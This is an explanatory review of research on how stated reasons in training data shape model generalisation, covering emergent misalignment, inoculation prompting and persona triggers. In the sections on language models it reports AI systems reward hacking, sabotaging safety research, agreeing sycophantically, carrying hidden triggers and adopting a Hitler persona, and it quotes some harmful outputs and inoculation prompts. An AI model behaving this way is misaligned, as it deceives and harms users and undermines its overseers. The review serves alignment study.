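Instructions and pay are the easiest details to add to the record, because whoever collects the data already knows them. They are most useful when they vary. *Level Design Patterns That Invoke Curiosity-Driven Exploration* describes a study in which 254 people played a 3D game with or without a goal, and with assured or unassured payment. Players also answered prompts about their emotions. With data like these, a learner can compare behaviour under a stated task with behaviour under none.

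Recording the circumstances is not enough if two of them always change together. *Leveling up fun* (2025) reports that players of Super Mario Maker seemed to care about their own progress, but the recordings couldn't rule out a simple preference for success. The researchers therefore built a game in which they could change the difficulty and the points independently. A robotics team could do something similar on a small scale by randomly assigning a few sessions to a different instruction or rate of pay. Guo, Ren and colleagues calculate that hiring the worse operators for the nut task saves money only if they earn less than a third of the better ones' hourly wage, but this calculation leaves out any effect of pay on how people work. Payment per demonstration might make them rush, and payment per hour might make them slow down.

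To measure practice and time on task, an auditor needs only a count of demonstrations and their times. The auditor could use the order of each operator's 50 demonstrations and the timing of breaks to look for the patterns that distinguish curiosity, habit and boredom. For radiologists, the equivalent measure is hours since the start of the shift.

The audience is easier to overlook. Lidayan and colleagues recorded the children in a museum and excluded those who had too much advice from onlookers. That suits a study of spontaneous play, but a study of showing off would need the excluded sessions. In the Facebook audit, users rated their posts while an interviewer watched their screen. The researchers argue that this did not distort the ratings, because the users didn't know the study was about race, and none of the 50 they asked guessed it.

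The demonstrator's own account is the most direct evidence of motive, but also the easiest to spoil. People often don't notice their habits, and asking about them beforehand can change the behaviour. Recording speech during the task avoids leading questions, but many of the Crafter players said nothing. A compromise might be to play back a few recordings soon after the session and ask the person what they were doing at each point. Some of the recordings should be ones without detours, so that the selection doesn't reveal the purpose.

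## Language models trained on the same examples with different stated motives

It is hard to change a person's motive without also changing what the person does, but language models allow a cleaner experiment. They learn from examples that pair a request with the answer the model should give. Researchers can change only the reason stated in the request, keep every answer the same, and test how the model behaves in other situations. This is like showing two robots the same walk to the window, telling only one that the person had heard a van, and comparing what the robots do in another kitchen.

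### Insecure code with and without a reason

Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned (further trained) existing models on answers that contained code with security flaws. The users had not asked for flaws, and the answers did not mention them. The models then also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, such as praising Nazis or giving dangerous medical advice, an effect called emergent misalignment. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes and extends this result. In OpenAI's GPT-4o, about 20% of answers to the test questions were misaligned, and 65% were when the researchers worded the prompts to resemble the coding tasks. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

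Betley and colleagues also trained models on two control datasets. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure answers, but the users asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. Neither dataset made the models broadly misaligned. (The work appeared in *Nature* in 2026.)

Betley and colleagues suggested that the educational request explains the flawed code without any malicious intent by the assistant. Suppose a learner weighs two explanations, that the assistant is helpful or that it is malicious. If a helpful assistant would write flawed code unasked 2% of the time and a malicious one 50% of the time (invented numbers), each example favours the malicious explanation by 25 to 1. If the user asks for flawed code for a class, both assistants would nearly always comply, so the examples favour neither explanation.

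Dubiński and colleagues repeated the educational control with GPT-4.1 in seven training runs. They sampled 100 answers to each of eight open questions, such as how to make money quickly, and almost none were misaligned. *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) found that models trained on the educational requests still wrote insecure code about as often as models trained without them. The stated reason therefore changed how the training generalised, but the models still learned the demonstrated behaviour.

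Other researchers have found emergent misalignment with different data. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports it in GPT-4o after training on bad advice in several subjects, but not after training on good advice. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) points out that even training on secure code can make a model somewhat less safe, so results should be compared with those of a control model. DeepSeek-V3.1 completed the same unfinished sentence with "end the friendship" after training on secure code, and with a plan to confront someone with a gun after training on insecure code.

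### Inoculation prompting

In 2025, two groups developed a similar idea into a general method called inoculation prompting. The designer adds a request for the unwanted behaviour to the training prompts, leaves the answers unchanged, and removes the request when the model is in use.

Tan and colleagues first tried this on GPT-4.1, using Spanish answers to maths problems, written in capital letters. Ordinary fine-tuning taught the model both traits. When every training example began with "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered new questions in English, often still in capitals. When the instruction was about capitals instead, the model later stopped using capitals but often still answered in Spanish.

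The next experiments used three datasets that cause emergent misalignment: insecure code, reward hacking (cheating that still earns a good score), and unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. Training with the line "You are a malicious, evil assistant" almost eliminated the broad misalignment in all three cases, but the models still learned the narrow behaviour.

Tan and colleagues also compared prompts for the insecure code. A prompt that described the subtle errors in the code worked, but a similar placebo that didn't mention the errors and a meaningless string of characters both failed.

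Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), whose paper is also called *Inoculation Prompting*, tested the method on smaller models in four settings.

| Model | What the training answers showed | Unwanted lesson | What the added instruction requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2 7B | Programs that pass only the visible test | Cheat on tests | Code that works only on that test |
| Llama 3 8B | High ratings for restaurant reviews that mention ambiance | Rate by topic | Higher ratings for such reviews |
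| Gemma 2B | Praise and agreement for users who are right | Agree with everyone | Treat the user's solution as correct |
| Qwen 2 7B | Persuasive but abusive replies | Be abusive | A mean reply |

Suitable instructions reduced the unwanted behaviour in every setting without much loss of the wanted skill. In the programming task, two of the four instructions led to more correct programs than the original model wrote, even though every training answer cheated. Unrelated instructions, such as one about avoiding a programming language, worked much worse, as did instructions that named the wrong topic in the restaurant task. An instruction to behave well that the researchers added only at test time also helped less.

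Even if inoculation prompting stops a model from learning an unwanted behavior, it does not teach the right one. The users in the Gemma data were always right, so no answer showed the model how to correct a mistake. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* reports that the method rarely produced genuine corrections on a version of this task designed to prevent shortcuts.

### Cheating that a model discovers for itself

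Models can also learn to cheat without being shown how, if they are rewarded for passing flawed tests. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train models this way at Anthropic. The models learned to cheat and then also sabotaged safety research. Dubiński and colleagues report that when the training prompt presented cheating as acceptable, the models still cheated, but their wider misalignment fell by 75 to 90%. Anthropic has since begun using this kind of prompt to train its Claude models.

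Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, reproduced both findings with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, using 103 programming problems whose incorrect tests rewarded cheating. The model became more misaligned as it learned to cheat. When the prompt described reward hacking as "aligned behavior in this case", the model still learned to cheat but scored about the same for misalignment as models that had never learned to. However, in a replication that Jose and Stastny cite, Golechha and colleagues (2026) found no measurable benefit from inoculation in the models they tested.

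### How an instruction can explain a behaviour away

*Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) describes inoculation in terms of an implicit reward. Leaving out a scale factor and a term that doesn't affect behaviour, the reward that would explain the change from the original model to the trained one is

r(x, y) = log q(y | x) − log π₀(y | x, prompt)

Here x is the request and y the answer, q is the distribution of answers that the training signal favours, and π₀ is the original model. The second term depends on the prompt. If the prompt already makes an answer likely, training has to change the model less.

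Suppose the training answers always contain flawed code and that, before training, the model would write such code 1% of the time under a neutral prompt and 50% when a teacher asks for it. The reward for flawed code is then ln(1/0.01) ≈ 4.6 points with the neutral prompt and ln(1/0.5) ≈ 0.7 points with the teacher's request. The request accounts for the 3.9-point difference. This is the additive model from earlier, with the prompt supplying R_side and training estimating the rest.

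The formula requires only that a prompt make the behaviour more likely, whether or not it states a motive. Wichers and colleagues found some support for this. In four of the five cases they tested, instructions that produced more of the unwanted behaviour before training tended to prevent more of it afterwards, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90. In the fifth, the instructions produced no cheating from Qwen 2 before training, yet some still worked well at preventing it afterwards. Those instructions may have made cheating more likely, but by too little to show up in the samples.

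The formula could also explain why a prompt about an evil assistant works so well, even though the prompt gives a bad motive instead of an innocent one. In the online discussion *Inoculation prompting*, a member of the project led by Wichers argues that the method works by prompting the model to behave worse than the training data. If the prompt makes openly malicious answers likely and the training answers are only subtly flawed, the remaining reward for malice is negative, so training would discourage malice.

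*Inoculation Adapters* (2026) replaces the inoculation prompt with a trained add-on that directly produces the unwanted trait. The method still improves selective learning, even though the add-on contains no reason for the behaviour. The success of inoculation is therefore not by itself evidence that a model infers a motive.

### Motive or wording

A model could also pass the usual tests by learning to misbehave only when it sees the training prompt, if the tests leave that prompt out. Riché and Warncke, in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, call this conditionalization. They studied seven set-ups and found that training with even a fixed, arbitrary prompt can keep a learned trait from appearing when that prompt is absent. Inoculation can suppress wanted traits in the same way. Varying the wording during training sometimes restored the wanted traits, but it often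 brought back the unwanted ones too. They could not determine how much of inoculation's benefit comes from conditionalization.

The placebo results are evidence against an explanation based only on wording, since a placebo is also a fixed phrase that is missing at test time. Tan and colleagues provide further evidence with an invented association. They first trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer in German when the prompt said "You are Alice" and in Spanish when it said "You are Bob", then trained it on German answers only. When the second round used the prompt "You are a helpful assistant", the model began to answer in German as Bob too, but when it used "You are Alice", the model still answered in Spanish as Bob. Without the first round, using the Alice prompt did not stop the model from answering in German as Bob.

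The Alice prompt therefore seems to have worked because of what the model had learned about Alice. The last comparison is imperfect, because the first round also taught the model that Bob speaks Spanish. In a similar experiment where Alice wrote in capitals, the Alice prompt had a weaker effect than a direct instruction.

*Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* applied strong inoculation prompts to three models with 6.9 billion parameters. The rate of misaligned answers fell from about 7% to 0.2–0.3%, and the prompts worked better than placebos. Some of the protection remained even when the prompt was present at test time, which should not have happened if the models had only learned to misbehave in response to the prompt.

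### When similar wording brings the behaviour back

Dubiński and colleagues report results that are harder to reconcile with an inferred motive. They put the eight test questions inside text about preparing materials for a class, with a note that the purpose was legitimate. GPT-4.1 models trained on the educational dataset then gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time. In one example, a model asked about gender roles answered that women belong in the kitchen. Models trained on secure code gave almost no misaligned answers to the same prompts.

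If the model had learned that a teacher wanted flawed code for a class, that would not have led it to give a sexist answer to another teacher. The innocent purpose should have been as good an explanation during the test as during training, but it triggered such answers instead. The effect was much weaker in GPT-4o, at 0.3%, so it may depend on the model.

Restoring an evil-assistant prompt is a less informative test, because that prompt is a request for bad behaviour. Dubiński and colleagues therefore also tried harmless prompts on models inoculated with it. Some of these brought misaligned answers back, including "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI", which had no such effect on the original model or on one trained on secure code.

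In another experiment, the researchers trained a model on data that leads it to adopt Hitler's persona when a question has a certain format. The inoculation prompt was "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Without inoculation, the model identified itself as Hitler in 31% of answers. With inoculation and no prompt at test time, the rate was 1% or less in seven of ten training runs. One run failed, and the researchers excluded it from further analysis. When they restored the prompt, the rate was close to 100%, and even "Never adopt any unexpected characters" could bring the persona back.

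The results varied widely between runs and prompts. With the inoculation prompt "When roleplaying, be funny!", some models never claimed to be Hitler, while others did in 90% of answers. Another prompt suppressed the persona in every run, and only very similar prompts restored it.

*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) finds that the unwanted behaviour returns more strongly when a test prompt puts the model in an internal state close to the one the inoculation prompt produces. This internal similarity predicts the effect better than similarity between the texts does. The evidence is correlational, but it suggests why a prompt and its opposite could both trigger the behaviour, since they concern the same thing.

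*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) tried to avoid accidental triggers by using an invented word that appears nowhere else. Negating the prompt or replacing the word with English synonyms still often brought out misaligned behaviour.

*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) also explains the behaviour by similarity instead of an inferred character. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the trained model tended to give more "evil" answers to test prompts that were closer to the training data in the original model's internal representation (average correlation of −0.73 between distance and evilness).

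The most plausible reading is that the meaning of the stated reason affects how far a behaviour spreads, but that the model associates the behaviour with a range of similar contexts rather than storing the reason as a person's motive. If so, a note about a van would prevent most of the tea robot's unnecessary trips to the window, but another mention of a van might send the robot there.

A designer can try to narrow that range. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) adds the inoculation prompt only to examples that show the unwanted trait, and trains the clean examples with neutral, unrelated and negated prompts. The training data then includes cases where similar wording should not change the model's behaviour. Dubiński and colleagues found that training a model on answers it generated itself under the inoculation prompt can also help. With GPT-4.1 and false answers to trivia questions, restoring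 the prompt produced 11.6% misaligned answers after training on the model's own answers, compared with 21.6% after training on another model's. Training on its own answers did not help Qwen3-32B.

### Giving the reasons in the answers or in documents

The stated motive can also be part of the response the model is trained on. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples in which an assistant had a chance to misbehave, for instance by sabotaging a rival system, but didn't. In similar test scenarios, the rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. They then generated new examples with extra instructions that made the assistant more likely to discuss its values and ethical reasons, and removed those instructions before training. The best version reduced the rate to about 3%.

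The assistant behaved well in both sets, so good behaviour alone can't explain the difference. But the answers were different, and the second set may have been better in other ways. In another dataset, where users asked for advice on ethical dilemmas, leaving out a final rewrite of the answers raised the rate of misbehaviour to 19%. That rewrite brought the answers closer to the principles Anthropic has written for Claude, so it changed their quality as well as the reasons given in them.

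Dubiński and colleagues come closer to a controlled comparison. They had Qwen3-32B write out its reasoning before it gave deliberately wrong trivia answers, then trained DeepSeek-V3.1 either on the full text or on the final answers alone. When they restored the inoculation prompt, 3.1% of answers were misaligned after training with the reasoning and 6.3% after training without it. The final answers were the same in both datasets, so the gap is some evidence that stated reasons limit how far a behaviour spreads.

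Jose and Stastny tested whether a model can learn the reason for cheating in advance. They trained Llama on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find weaknesses. The model then described reward hacking favourably, even when challenged. But after it learned to cheat, it became more misaligned than models that had not read the documents, scoring 0.37 to 0.55 across training runs compared with their 0.25 to 0.36. Part of this gap existed before the model learned to cheat, but the gap remained when the researchers excluded the test that accounted for most of the earlier difference.

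Documents did influence later learning when they introduced a new association. After training on documents that said reward hackers prefer to judge actions by their consequences, the model gave more answers that judged actions this way once it had learned to cheat. Jose and Stastny also cite work by Chloe Li and colleagues (2026), in which documents linked certain cheese preferences to pro-American values. Training a model on one trait could then strengthen the other.

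Jose and Stastny conclude that documents on this scale can add an association but not override one the model learned in its original training, such as the link between cheating and malice. A model's ability to repeat the right explanation is therefore poor evidence that it will generalise accordingly.

### Choosing the reason to state

In all the prompting experiments, the researchers chose the motive, so the model never had to work it out from behaviour. A designer using the method on recorded demonstrations needs to know or guess the motive, which few datasets include.

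The guess doesn't always have to be precise. Tan and colleagues trained models on data where a hidden trigger in the request led to insecure code. A prompt that mentioned "an unusual token" protected the model almost as intended, even though it didn't name the trigger or identify the affected examples. Wichers and colleagues found that adding inoculation prompts to clean data did not significantly harm performance on the tasks they tested, though it made one model worse at following instructions.

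The exact wording can still matter a great deal. In Tan and colleagues' experiments, prompts with the word "malicious" almost eliminated emergent misalignment, while "You are evil" was much less effective. Wichers and colleagues found that telling a model to "respond" as if the user were correct worked much worse than telling it to "behave" that way, though a person would probably infer the same motive from both instructions.

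Success is also hard to measure, because researchers in these experiments don't infer an explicit reward function that they could compare with a true one. They mostly count bad answers, but *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) shows that two models with the same overall rate of bad answers can be misaligned in quite different ways.

Much of the training data is synthetic and has one deliberate flaw, such as a false answer to every trivia question. Real demonstrators mix their motives and change them during a session. A more realistic test would train two models on the same recorded errands, include the demonstrators' own explanations of their detours in only one model's training data, and have both models plan the errands in a new building.
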